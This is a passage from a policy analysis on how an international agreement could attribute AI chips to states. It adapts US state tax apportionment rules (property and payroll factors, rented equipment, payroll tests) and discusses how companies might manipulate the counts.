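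The data centre sale at the start of this section involves a special-purpose company. Outside investors own the company, its only asset is a data centre, and a technology company uses all of it. If the investors hold most of the votes, the control test excludes the chips from the technology company's group. The commission's model lets officials bring in an excluded company when the arrangement avoids tax, but only if that company belongs to the same unitary business, which also requires common control. A technology company could therefore run a very large fleet of chips and report almost none of them.

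Epoch AI, whose estimates of chip ownership are the most detailed available, avoids the problem by not following legal title. It attributes compute "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and credits jointly financed data centres to the technology company behind them, citing some of xAI's sites and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre as examples. A researcher can do this case by case, but a treaty needs a test that a company can apply to itself. One candidate is to assign chips to the group that operates them and decides which jobs they run, rather than to investors who only hold title to the building.

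### Choosing the unit

The base also needs a unit, and the candidates differ mainly in how much someone has to measure.

| Unit | What someone must record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | serial numbers | differences in speed between old and new chips |
| H100-equivalents owned | serial numbers and chip models | whether the chips are installed, and since when |
| Installed capacity over the year | chip models and the dates each chip entered and left service | whether installed chips are busy or idle |
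| Computation performed | usage records from every data centre | capacity that stands ready but unused |

A plain chip count is easy to audit and gives odd results. The H100-equivalent corrects for speed, measured on 8-bit arithmetic:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)**

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as 0.656 of an H100. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or about 459,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is 470,000, and the difference probably comes from rounding the chip count.

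Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so about 182,000 of them would match the Indiana campus's computing power of 459,000 H100s. If only chips were counted, the campus would look almost four times as large as a GB200 site with the same computing power. A cap on the number of chips would also push companies towards the fastest chips, which the people setting the cap would be unlikely to want.

The conversion uses the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. It leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which both affect how fast a large model runs, and it does not count the 4-bit arithmetic that newer chips can do. An agreement would have to fix the reference speeds in a published table and decide who may add to it. Otherwise, manufacturers would change national totals by choosing what to print on their data sheets.

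The total also depends on when chips are counted, because the industry is growing fast and a delivered chip may wait weeks or months before it runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's working capacity at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Counting chips on installation rather than on delivery could therefore change the world total by several million H100-equivalents.

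A similar question is how to count chips installed during the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A count on 31 December 2025 gives 1.74 million, while averaging the two year-end figures gives 1.06 million. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, the true average over the year was about 0.9 million. Weighting each chip by the days it was in service gives the true average directly. It also removes the incentive to delay switching on a new data centre from December to January, and stops counting old chips on the day their owner retires them.

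Electricity is a poor unit for measuring compute, although outsiders can observe a site's power supply. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's conversion of that figure into chips has a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide partly because it is unclear whether the gigawatts include cooling. Power readings are more useful as a check on what a company declares.

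Computation performed is the only unit that leaves out idle chips. One H100 running at its rated speed all year would carry out about 6 × 10²² operations, though in practice a chip does much less. Computation performed is the better measure if the agreement is about what AI systems do or who benefits from them. But a data centre operator may know only how many hours a customer rented, not what the chips did in those hours, and a full record would reveal much about the customer's business. An agreement that limits what a government or company could do with its chips should count idle ones too, since someone can put them to work the next day.

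The base and the property factor should use the same unit, whichever unit is chosen. Suppose the base is work done, the property factor is installed chips, and the 400,000 H100-equivalents in B sit idle all year while the rest run. B still has 40% of the installed chips, so under equal weights the property factor alone would attribute to B the yearly work of 80,000 H100-equivalents, all of it done in other states.

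For most purposes, installed capacity in H100-equivalents, averaged over the days of the year, looks like the best compromise. Calculating it requires each chip's model, location, and dates of installation and removal, but not customers' usage records.

### Provider or tenant

Amazon owns the chips at the Indiana campus, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is their only or main user. If Amazon reports the chips as the provider and Anthropic reports them as the tenant, 470,000 H100-equivalents are counted as 940,000. If Amazon has to report only the chips it uses itself and Anthropic only the chips it owns, the campus is not counted at all.

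Rented chips can be counted twice or not at all, even if nobody lies. If the provider's state counts by provider and the tenant's state counts by tenant, both include the chips, while neither does if each state uses the other's rule. The amounts involved are large, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of which belonged to their cloud suppliers. Some chips could be counted three times, because Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers.

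Epoch AI prevents this in its ownership figures by crediting rented chips to the cloud company. It also credits all of Google's TPU chips to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, though it plans to revisit the practice for TPUs as outside customers such as Anthropic begin to buy them. It estimates compute by user in a separate series, and adding the two series together would count the rented chips twice.

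A formula also has to count chips either by provider or by customer. Counting by provider is much easier to administer. A few large companies own most of the chips and know their serial numbers, models and locations. They can report idle chips, which have no customer, and their records don't change every time someone rents a machine for a few hours.

The drawback of a provider rule is that the formula would give almost no weight to where an AI laboratory's users and researchers are. OpenAI has around a billion users, but its own base would be close to zero under this rule. The formula would instead divide the chips according to the location of the cloud company's staff and customers, and one of those customers is OpenAI, in the United States. A user state such as C could lose most of its share, unless the sales factor counted the people who use the laboratory's models instead of the laboratory.

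A tenant rule includes the right staff and customers. It also matches responsibility better, because the tenant decides what to train. But the tenant is not always clear. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the laboratories' models through their own cloud services and chips. Epoch AI counts this computing as Anthropic's when it serves Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It leaves the equivalent computing at Microsoft out of OpenAI's total, because OpenAI did not pay for it and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue. These choices may change the two laboratories' totals by 10% to 25%. The machines do the same kind of work in both cases, and a new contract could move them from one company's base to the other's.

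The commission's regulations require a corporation that belongs to two unitary groups to choose one and stay with it. Allowing the same free choice for chips would be risky, because the provider and the tenant would settle on whichever base produced the lower charge and share the saving.

A fixed rule would be safer. The operator could report every chip and name any tenant that has exclusive use of it for, say, a year or more. Those chips would count in the tenant's base. All others, including short rentals and idle chips, would stay in the base of the operator, which is best able to count them. Since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, this rule would attribute much of the leading laboratories' compute to the states where their staff and users are. The rule would have to add renewals together, because some tenants would sign eleven-month contracts to stay below the threshold.

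## Measuring and defending the property factor

Once an agreement has specified whose base a chip belongs to, it must also specify which state the chip counts in, and for how much. In American tax law, the property factor settles both questions for factories, shops and trucks by crediting a state with the capital that a business uses there. Gandhi (2020), in *The Forgotten Factor, Part II*, counted 20 states that still used it.

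### The tax rule, step by step

UDITPA, the states' model statute, sets out the property factor in a few lines, and the model rules of the Multistate Tax Commission (2023) fill in the details. A company calculates the factor as follows:

1. List the land, buildings, machines and stock that it owns or rents and uses in the business, leaving out intangible property such as patents.
2. Value what it owns at original cost.
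3. Value what it rents at eight times the net annual rent, which is normally the rent it pays minus any rent it receives from subtenants.
4. Average the value of the owned property over the year.
5. Divide the total for the state by the total everywhere.

The rule leaves out intangibles because a patent has no location other than the one its owner reports. Excluding them can have a large effect. In an Oregon Supreme Court case about a subsidiary of the Crocker banking group, both sides agreed that counting intangibles would have cut the subsidiary's 1980 Oregon property factor from 0.502% to 0.033%. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Property Factor*, a manual for the state's auditors, counts computer hardware but not software. An AI company's trained models would presumably be excluded too, however valuable they are.

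The property factor includes property that a company uses or could use. A temporarily idle plant counts, and so do reserves. A building under construction does not count until the business starts using it. It then stays in the factor until a definite event, such as a sale, removes it, or until the company has stopped holding it for the business for an extended period, normally five years. An agreement on compute could copy most of these rules. But five years may be most of an AI chip's working life, so the agreement would need a shorter period, or proof that the company had removed or destroyed the chips.

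Original cost ignores wear. If a company buys a factory for $500,000 and spends $100,000 on remodelling it, the factory counts as $600,000 however old it gets. The drafters called this choice "admittedly arbitrary", in a comment that the Oregon Supreme Court quoted in *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. Department of Revenue* (1986). They argued that companies already have the figure in their books and that using it avoids differences between depreciation methods. They added that the act only divides income and does not set the tax. If a company's property is equally old in every state, ignoring wear overstates all of it in the same proportion, and the shares don't change.

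Even a figure from the books can depend on an accounting choice, and for a few years the original cost of an oil well also depended on the state. Oil companies may add certain drilling costs to the recorded cost of a well or deduct them from income immediately. Pauley Petroleum deducted them, so California left them out of the company's property factor, and the California State Board of Equalization upheld the exclusion in *Appeal of Pauley Petroleum, Inc* (1982). Four years later the Oregon court counted the same kind of costs in Atlantic Richfield's factor, because at least four other states did and nobody could show that any state with the uniform act did otherwise.

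### Owned and rented equipment

If the formula ignored rented property, a company could shrink its property factor in a state by renting everything there. Multiplying yearly rent by eight gives a figure comparable with a purchase price. Gandhi connects this multiple with credit-rating companies, which used it to estimate the debt implied by a long lease. Accounting standards have since required companies to put such leases on their balance sheets at a calculated value, but the states have kept the multiple.

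Suppose a company owns a machine in one state, which cost $100,000, and rents an identical one in another for $12,500 a year. At eight times its annual rent, the rented machine also counts as $100,000, so each state has half of the company's property. The multiple therefore works for things that rent for about an eighth of their price each year, as a long-lived building might.

If the machine lasts only four years, its owner has to charge at least $25,000 a year to recover the price. The rented machine then counts as $200,000, and its state has two thirds of the property, even though the machines are identical. AI chips go out of date quickly, so under this rule a rented chip would count for much more than an owned one.

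### Dollars, electricity or computing power

Original cost also gives old chips too much weight, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one that cost about as much. With other equipment, it can give new property too much weight. In a property-tax dispute, the Utah State Tax Commission's *Order of Approval* records that a company's property in Utah was newer than the rest of its system, and that historical cost therefore tended to shift value into Utah. The likely reason is inflation, which would have made the newer equipment cost more.

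Suppose the chips in state B, the host state in the running example, are an older generation. Per H100-equivalent, they cost twice as much as the company's other chips and use one and a half times as much electricity.

| Measure of property | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) | B's equal-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Electrical capacity | 41.7% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 20.0% |
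| Original cost | 35.7% | 57.1% | 7.1% | 22.4% |

B has most of the company's property when measured by original cost, although the chips there provide only 40% of the computing power. If the formula used only the property factor, it would attribute about 571,000 H100-equivalents to B, which hosts 400,000.

Original cost also depends on who designed the chip. A company that buys from Nvidia records a price that includes Nvidia's profit, while a company that designs its own chips records what it paid to have them made. It may deduct the design costs at once, as Pauley did with its drilling, and California's manual still applies the Pauley reasoning to research and software costs. A company with Nvidia chips in A and its own chips in B would therefore report too small a share in B. But when one member of a group sells equipment to another, the manual normally keeps the seller's original cost,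 so the group can't raise a state's share by selling chips to itself at a higher price.

Electrical capacity, already a poor unit for the base, would also distort the shares. A data centre in a hot climate needs more power for cooling, and a new site may have a connection far larger than its current chips require. Old chips also do less work per watt, so B's share is too high on this measure as well.

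H100-equivalents are the best of the three measures for an agreement about computing power. They also match the unit of the base. They make the multiple of eight unnecessary, because a rented H100 counts as one H100 whatever the rent. Original cost would make more sense if the agreement divided AI companies' profit or investment.

### A location share in US export controls

The United States briefly had a rule that depended on how each company distributed its compute worldwide. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which revised the export controls on advanced chips. The rule combined relative shares with absolute caps on the chips that companies could deploy in each country, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

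The relative shares applied to companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally. If such a company met strict security standards, it could become a "Universal Verified End User" and build abroad without a licence for each shipment. It could place no more than 7% of its global AI computing capacity (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) in any one country outside the favoured group, and no more than 25% in all those countries together.

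If B were outside the favoured group, the company in the example could keep 70,000 H100-equivalents there instead of 400,000. The limit would rise as the company's worldwide compute grew, and with a total of 5.7 million H100-equivalents it could keep all 400,000 in B. Such a share limit keeps most of a company's compute in favoured countries, but it does not cap how much compute a host country may have.

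It also gives the company a reason to argue about what counts. Each chip in B that the company leaves out of its report makes room for another, and each extra chip it reports at home raises the limit in B slightly. The rule's national caps may have created a similar incentive. According to the White House, orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. The exemption was for buyers such as universities, but it might also have tempted larger buyers to split their orders.

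The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so nobody found out how companies would have responded. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. US policy has since shifted its focus to who uses the chips, which a location share cannot show, as in the 2026 rule against renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese firms.

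### Choosing where to build

A company can always lower a state's property factor by putting its chips somewhere else. In the earlier example, B charged nothing for each H100-equivalent attributed to it and C charged $300 a year, so moving a chip from C to B saved $100 a year under equal weights. Electricity prices may matter more. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts all year, a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual power cost by about $123. At these levels, the charge might determine which of two similar sites a company chooses, but it would rarely outweigh much cheaper power.

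Economists describe a weight on property as a tax on capital in the state. *The Impact of Single Sales Factor Apportionment on State Tax Revenues* (Jaros 2025) starts from this idea and studies the effects of states removing the tax by moving to a formula based on sales alone. In the raw figures, taxable corporate income was about 7% higher in the year after a state's change than in the year before it. The statistical estimate over eight years is a fall of 29%, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. These figures are weak evidence about investment because a state's taxable income depends on sales under the new formula, so a factory could move into the state without changing that income much.

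Legislators have acted as if investment does respond. Florida normally gives property a quarter of the weight, but according to CCH's *State Tax SmartCharts*, a corporation making capital expenditures of at least $250 million may choose a formula based on sales alone. Jaros also found that states with more revenue from taxes on oil, gas and minerals were less likely to adopt the sales-only formula. We would expect this if states drop the property factor to attract capital, because an oil field can't leave. But the comparison doesn't control for other differences between states, so something else may explain it. However, an Arizona Senate bill, *corporate tax; business income; allocation* (2026), would end most companies' option to use sales alone and give property a quarter of the weight again.

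Jaros distinguishes resources that can never move from investment that becomes immobile once made. A data centre is closer to the second kind. States can compete for it until construction starts. After that, the building and its power connection stay where they are, although the company may send the next generation of chips elsewhere. A charge on compute would therefore mostly affect new sites and replacement chips.

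No counting rule can prevent the actual relocation of property. An agreement can only reduce the reward for moving it, by giving property less weight in the formula or by narrowing the gap between states' charges.

Under a profit tax, a company can also gain by reporting more property in places that tax it lightly. The extra property reduces every other state's share, while the profit stays the same. Procter & Gamble, for example, had rights over 3.5 million acres of forest in Alberta and valued them at $399 million in its worldwide total, which lowered California's share. According to the California manual, the tax agency instead proposed a rent of $15.80 per square mile, which, multiplied by eight, gives a value of about $0.7 million for the whole forest. The state's appeal board rejected both figures.

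This trick works badly when the base consists of chips, because each extra chip also adds to the total and raises the company's bill even in B, as the earlier example showed.

### Selling chips and renting them back

Changing who owns a chip is much cheaper than moving it. Suppose the company sells half of its chips in B to an unrelated host (a firm that runs data centres for others) and rents them back, so that it still runs the same jobs on the same machines. If the formula ignores rented chips, the company reports 800,000 H100-equivalents, of which 200,000 are in B. B's property factor falls from 40% to 25%, and its equal-weight share from 16.7% to 11.7%.

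Under a profit tax, the sale would change only the share. With compute, it also removes 200,000 H100-equivalents from the company's base. The formula now attributes 93,333 to B, down from 166,667. A's attribution falls by 80,000 and C's by 46,667, although the chips on their territory have not changed.

If the host does not report, the missing 200,000 H100-equivalents become unattributed compute. If it does report, has all its staff in B, and has the company in A as its only customer, the formula attributes two thirds of them to B and one third to A. B would then have a total of 226,667 H100-equivalents, more than before the sale, and only C would end up with substantially less. A company could therefore help C stay under a cap by selling chips in B.

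In a 1987 case before the California State Board of Equalization, a company had 83.19% of its sales and all of its payroll in California but neither owned nor rented property anywhere. The company counted its property factor as zero, which gives California 61.1% of its income when sales, payroll and property are weighted equally. The tax agency dropped the property factor and averaged the other two, which gives 91.6%. Averaging the remaining factors would not help with compute. If rented chips did not count, an AI developer that sold all its chips and rented them back would have a base of zero, leaving no compute to divide among states.

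The obvious defence is to count rented chips, as UDITPA does with rented property, but the result depends on how much they count for. The table assumes that all the company's chips cost the same per H100-equivalent and that the annual rent on hosted chips is a quarter of their purchase price.

| Treatment of the 200,000 rented H100-equivalents | B's property factor | B's equal-weight share |
|---|---|---|
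| Not counted | 25% | 11.7% |
| Counted by computing power | 40% | 16.7% |
| Dollar values, with rent multiplied by eight | 50% | 20.0% |

Only the count by computing power leaves B's share unchanged. The tax rule would raise it, so a company might own its chips in C, where the charge is high, and rent them in B to make B's share look larger.

Counting rented chips also requires a rule on who reports them. Under UDITPA, an owner and a tenant can both count the same building, because each uses it to divide its own profit. Doing the same with compute would count the chips twice. The previous section's rule on long exclusive rentals avoids this.

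The next move would be to stop calling the payment rent. Castle & Cooke, a fruit company, shipped its produce in refrigerated vessels owned by others and counted the charges as rent. According to the California manual, the state's appeal board decided that the charges were payments for transport, because the owners kept control of the ships and crews. The manual similarly tells auditors to check whether a computer rental is really a fee for computer services. Most cloud contracts would probably count as services under that test, since the cloud company keeps the machines in its own building and its own staff maintain them.

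An agreement on compute should therefore base attribution on who has exclusive use of the capacity, regardless of who controls the hardware. It should also count reserved capacity even when the host may move the customer between servers. Tax auditors check whether an owner can supply substitute property, but a customer guaranteed 200,000 H100-equivalents has the same computing power whichever chips supply it.

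Exclusive use would also cover chips that a company gets free of charge. Union Carbide operated four nuclear facilities for the US government and paid no rent. California's appeal board decided that the facilities belonged in the company's property factor at a reasonable market rent, and the parties then argued over competing appraisals. If a government or an investor let an AI company use a data centre for free, an inspector could count the chips without estimating their market rent.

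An anti-abuse rule could deal with chip sales made just before a reporting period. Under the commission's model rules, if a company leaves a commonly controlled group and common control returns within two years, the tax agency may treat the group as if it had never broken up. Similarly, an agreement could keep chips in the seller's base if the seller regains the use of them within two years, even under contracts too short to meet the usual threshold.

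The company could get around this rule by selling one set of chips and renting a different set from another host, so officials would have to compare its capacity before and after the sale instead of tracking serial numbers. The rule also doesn't cover a company that has always rented from unrelated hosts and never sold any chips. Counting long rentals is the more important defence because it covers both cases.

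### Installing and removing chips around reporting dates

The usual tax method averages the value of property at the start and end of the year, which can be far off when values change in between. In an example from the model rules, a company's property is worth $2,000 in January, rises to $25,000 in October and is back at $2,000 in December. Averaging only January and December gives $2,000, while averaging all twelve months gives $10,000. The rules let the tax agency require monthly figures when values fluctuate this much.

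A company with chips in C could exploit the simpler method by disconnecting them for a few days around New Year. The daily count recommended earlier for the base prevents this, and the rule for movable property is a precedent. Under California's manual, a truck or crane counts in the state at its value multiplied by the days it spent there and divided by the days the business could use it. The commission's rules explicitly include leased electronic equipment, so a server that crosses a border in June would count partly in each state.

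A daily count also needs a rule for when each chip starts to count. Some electronics companies keep new machines in an account for unfinished construction while they test them in real production, and the California manual tells auditors to count such machines because they are already earning income. AI companies could delay the count in the same way, by training a model on a new cluster for months before formally accepting it from the builder. The count should start when a chip first does useful work, regardless of the formal acceptance date.

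More frequent figures may also be less reliable. Craig Corporation objected to quarterly averages because auditors had checked only its annual inventory figures. The California board allowed them anyway, since the same data went into both the state and worldwide totals and any flaws were unlikely to distort the ratio. That reasoning is weaker for compute, because the chips are also the base being apportioned. If a company understates its chips by 10% everywhere, each state's share stays the same, but the amount of compute attributed to it falls by 10%.

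## Measuring and defending the payroll factor

If a company misreports its wages, the formula attributes too much compute to some states and too little to others, but the total stays the same. In that respect payroll is a safer factor than property, though it is harder to explain why wages should affect the attribution of chips at all.

### Where an employee counts

The California Franchise Tax Board's *Payroll Factor*, another chapter of the state's audit manual, defines the factor as what a company pays its employees in the state divided by what it pays employees everywhere. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Model Compact Article IV. Division of Income* (2023) defines pay to include salaries, commissions and any other reward for personal services.

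An employee who works in several states normally counts in only one of them. UDITPA has a sequence of tests, and officials stop at the first one that gives an answer:

1. If the employee does all the work in one state, the pay counts there.
2. If work outside a state is only incidental, such as a short trip or a single transaction, the pay still counts in that state.
3. Otherwise the pay counts at the employee's base of operations, the place where the employee starts work and to which he or she regularly returns for instructions, messages or supplies.
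4. If there is no such base, the pay counts in the state from which the employer directs the work.
5. If neither the base nor the place of direction is in a state where the employee works, the pay counts where the employee lives.

Under the Utah Code, the last three tests assign pay to a state only if the employee does some of the work there. This matters for remote staff. Suppose the AI company in the running example has an engineer who lives in C, the user state, and maintains software on the chips in B, the host state. Her manager is in A, the home state.

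| Where she works | Deciding test | State that counts her pay |
|---|---|---|
| At home in C all year | place of work | C |
| At home, with one week of meetings in A | incidental work | C |
| Alternate weeks at home and at the head office in A | base of operations | A |
| At home and at customers' offices in B, never in A | residence | C |

The third row could be disputed because California's definition of a base does not require the place to belong to the employer, so C could claim her home as her base. The Code of Maine Rules' *Payroll value and factor* requires a place of business of the taxpayer, here the employer, which would rule out most homes. A Wisconsin tax rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature gives the example of a saleswoman who works from home in Iowa and sells in Iowa, Illinois and Wisconsin. The rule treats her as having no base, and Wisconsin counts all her pay because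 her employer directs her from there.

The importance of an employee's work does not affect which state their pay is counted in. In a 1986 case in the California manual, two employees of Photo-Marker worked in California but often travelled to New York as officers of the parent company. Photo-Marker argued that their executive duties in New York mattered more. The state's appeal board counted their pay in California because they were there long-term and could do the New York work on short trips.

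If the company's 10,000 employees earn equal pay and the formula weights its factors equally, each employee accounts for about 33 of the company's H100-equivalents. An engineer who works only from her home in C adds all 33 to C's total, although her instructions come from A and the chips are in B.

### What payroll would stand for

In a profit tax, payroll represents labour's contribution to the profit. Installed capacity doesn't depend on labour in this way, because a chip has the same computing power whoever is on the payroll. The most plausible reason to include payroll in a compute formula is that staff control what the chips do.

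Control could mean directing training runs, having authority to change or stop a system, or knowing how to build one. The people who fit each description may work in different states. The company's figures in the table are invented.

| Staff who count | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) | Equal-weight shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, by wages | 80% | 5% | 15% | 56.7%, 16.7%, 26.7% |
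| Those who direct training runs | 95% | 0% | 5% | 61.7%, 15.0%, 23.3% |
| Those who can change or stop a system | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50.0%, 21.7%, 28.3% |
| Technical experts | 70% | 2% | 28% | 53.3%, 15.7%, 31.0% |

The case for a payroll factor is that a state's control over the people who run AI compute is a reason to hold it responsible for that compute. A government can question the people on its territory and order them to stop a training run, even if the chips are abroad. Staff are also harder to move than recorded sales. A company can route a sale through another subsidiary with a new contract, but to move a research team it has to persuade people to relocate, and some will resign instead.

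However, control does not divide in proportion to wages. If twenty people in A can shut down every chip the company has, A's government can reach the whole fleet through them, not just 80% of it. Giving twenty people in C the same authority would give C's government the same reach without reducing A's. These powers overlap, as the legal claims of host and home governments do, so they don't add up to 100%. Total wages are also a rough measure of any kind of control because they include the pay of lawyers, cooks and sales staff.

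Tax law has a concept closer to control, called "commercial domicile". The Multistate Tax Commission defines it as the principal place from which a business is directed or managed. But a company has only one such place, so using it would assign the whole factor to A and return to counting by headquarters.

### Few staff, unequal pay and AI agents

A finished data centre needs few people for its size. In the example, B has 500 employees and 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 800 per employee, while A has about 63. Hiring one more technician in B would raise B's attributed compute by about 32 H100-equivalents, as much as installing another 86 H100s there. Under a cap, the payroll factor would therefore penalise a host state for adding the permanent jobs it hoped to gain.

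Many more people may work on the site during construction. California counts the wages a company pays its own employees to put up a building for its business, even though the company records those wages as part of the building's cost. It does not count the wages an outside construction firm pays. So B's share would rise during construction if the company used its own builders, but not if it hired a contractor.

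Differences in pay distort the factor further. Suppose the company pays each employee $400,000 a year in A and $100,000 in B and C. A then has 80% of the staff but 94.1% of the payroll, and its equal-weight share rises from 56.7% to 61.4%. Multinationals have objected to the same effect in California. Some adjusted their foreign payroll figures up to American wage levels, arguing that a dollar of labour earns more profit in a low-wage country. In the *Container Corporation* case of 1983, the US Supreme Court accepted that wage differences could distort the result but upheld California's formula, because any tax system involves some distortion. Using headcount instead would avoid the problem, but it would count a part-time cleaner the same as a chief scientist. The European Union's proposals split the factor between pay and headcount.

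Paying employees in shares also makes wages erratic. Under the California rules, most ordinary stock options count as pay in the year the employee exercises them, at the value of the shares minus what the employee pays. Options that qualify for special federal tax treatment generally do not count. Suppose the company pays every employee $300,000, a total of $3 billion, and staff in A then exercise ordinary options and gain another $3 billion. A's payroll factor rises from 80% to 90% for that year, and the formula attributes 33,333 more H100-equivalents to A because the share price rose. An agreement on compute should count only base salaries, or average pay over several years.

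AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do part of the work at AI companies, but they receive no wages, so their work does not count toward payroll. If agents replaced the same proportion of staff in every state, each state's share of payroll would not change, but they may replace customer support staff in one state long before they replace researchers in another. If agents take over the work of half the 1,500 employees in C, C's payroll factor falls from 15% to 8.1%, and the formula attributes about 23,000 fewer H100-equivalents to C, although its customers receive the same service.

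Even if the cuts are uniform, each remaining employee counts for more. If the company shrank to 1,000 people with the same chips, one person would account for 333 H100-equivalents instead of 33. The Government of Canada's *Income Tax Regulations*, which divide corporate income among the provinces, normally give half the weight to revenue and half to wages, and use revenue alone if a company pays no wages. If a company had only one employee, half of its income would still be assigned to the province where that person works.

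Kansas had a different safeguard, which let a company drop the payroll factor if its payroll share in the state was more than twice the average of its property and sales shares, according to CCH's chart for 2023. In the example, A's payroll share would have to exceed 90% for A to drop the factor. The rule addresses a lopsided payroll but not a tiny one. An agreement on compute could limit how many H100-equivalents one employee can account for and move any remaining weight to the other factors.

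Counting AI agents as staff would not help. An agent has no location of its own, so officials would have to assign it to the location of its chips, its user or its human supervisor, and the formula already counts all three.

### Contractors, leased staff and job titles

US states generally count only employees. California's test for an employee is whether the company has the right to control how a person works, as well as the result. Lipps, a manufacturer, paid a Mexican company to assemble its products and included the Mexican workers' wages in its own payroll, which reduced California's share. In 1987 the appeal board took those wages out because Lipps neither paid the workers directly nor controlled how they worked. The manual also gives a practical reason for excluding agents and brokers, which is that they pay their own rent and travel out of their commissions, so a commission is not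 comparable to a wage.

Suppose the AI company replaces half of its payroll in A with payments to contractors. Payroll in A falls from 80 units to 40 and the group's total payroll falls from 100 to 60, so A's payroll factor drops from 80% to 66.7%. The formula then attributes 44,444 fewer H100-equivalents to A, 33,333 more to C and 11,111 more to B.

The company might not want this. Under the charges in the earlier example ($100 a year per H100-equivalent in A, nothing in B and $300 in C), its bill would rise by about $5.6 million because compute would move from A to the more expensive C. Turning half its staff in C into contractors would save it about $4.7 million. But if A were close to a cap, A's government might encourage the change that raises the company's bill.

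Leasing staff from an agency is a milder form of the same tactic. Maine's rule counts payments to employee-leasing and temporary staffing companies as the client's own payroll, but excludes independent contractors. A bill in the Kansas Legislature's 2023–2024 session likewise names the client, not the leasing firm, as the employer for the payroll factor.

A company could also place its staff in a separate company. Combined reporting adds that company's wages back if it belongs to the group. Canada has a more specific rule for when one company's employee does work for a related company in a province where the related company has a permanent place of business. If the related company's own staff could be expected to do that kind of work, the wages for it count as the related company's payroll, and the employer subtracts them from its own to avoid double counting. The rule extends to unrelated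 companies if the minister finds that they made the arrangement to reduce provincial tax.

The part about unrelated companies would matter most in an agreement on compute. Suppose the company sells its data centres in B to an outside host and rents all the chips back on long contracts. The chips stay in the company's base, but the 500 employees now work for the host. B's payroll factor falls to zero, and its attributed compute falls by 16,667 H100-equivalents. A consistent rule would assign the staff who run a data centre to the same group as its chips. Where a host serves several tenants, the rule could divide the host's staff among them by capacity.

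Staff in a state outside the agreement create another gap. California's manual describes "nowhere payroll", the wages a company pays to staff in a state that cannot tax it. These wages remain in the worldwide total but count toward no state's share, and no throwback rule reassigns them to another state. If the company moved 1,000 of its 10,000 jobs from C to a non-member, 33,333 H100-equivalents would become unattributed compute. Leaving those wages out of the total would spread that compute among the members instead.

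Counting only the staff who control the systems would bring the factor closer to its purpose but make it much easier to manipulate. If 200 people direct the company's training runs, each accounts for 1,667 H100-equivalents. Moving one of them from C to B would save $500,000 a year, which might well cover the move and a higher salary. Giving the same job title to someone already in B would cost almost nothing. Records of who can start or stop a job would be better evidence than titles, but a company can change those permissions in minutes.

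Total wages are easier to check. California's auditors compare the payroll factor with the reports employers file for unemployment and payroll taxes, but no existing tax report shows who can stop a training run. A broad payroll factor is therefore practical but measures control badly. A narrow one would measure control better, but only if companies reported honestly.

### Did jobs move when states cut the payroll weight?

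A tax review by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts compares the payroll weight to a tax on employment. If the comparison is right, a state that cuts the weight should gain jobs. Goolsbee and Maydew (2000) ran the best-known test of this in *Coveting thy neighbor's manufacturing*, which followed employment in the states from 1978 to 1994. They estimated that cutting the payroll weight from one third to one quarter raised manufacturing employment in an average state by about 1.1%. The gains were mostly in durable goods and grew over time. Other states lost jobs, and the average effect on total employment was close to zero.

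In their 1998 working paper, Goolsbee and Maydew estimated the gain from the same change at about 3% and called the result highly robust. They concluded that every job a state gained this way came from another state, and that the country would be better off with a federal formula.

Even a 1.1% rise in employment is large for the money involved. In a state with a 7% tax, a manufacturer whose profit is half its payroll pays at most $1.17 in tax on the payroll factor for every $100 of wages in the state if the factor's weight is one third, and at most $0.88 if it is one quarter. Cutting the weight from one third to one quarter therefore saves about 0.3% of labour costs, and for the estimate to hold, that saving would have to raise employment by 1.1%. This is possible if companies can easily expand one existing plant instead of another.

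Merriman (2015), in *A Replication of “Coveting Thy Neighbor’s Manufacturing”*, collected the data again and reproduced the most widely cited result. However, he found that the results depended on fairly arbitrary choices about the sample, and that the widely cited result did not come from the preferred statistical model. That model showed no statistically significant effect in either the original article or his own data. An expanded model also showed none once he accounted for correlation between observations from the same state, as is now common practice. More recent data gave only weak support. Jaros lists the original finding as replicated, which is true of the widely cited result but leaves out most of what Merriman found.

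Clausing (2016), in *The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment*, studied state tax changes from 1986 to 2012 and found that, with adequate controls, employment, investment and sales did not respond noticeably to state corporate tax policy, although tax revenue did. Other studies that Jaros reviews do find effects. Swenson, using data on individual firms in five states from 2002 to 2008, estimated that switching to a sales-only formula raised employment at local firms and reduced it at firms from other states. Giroud and Rauh found that changes in state tax rates significantly affected employment, but a tax rate affects much more than the payroll factor.

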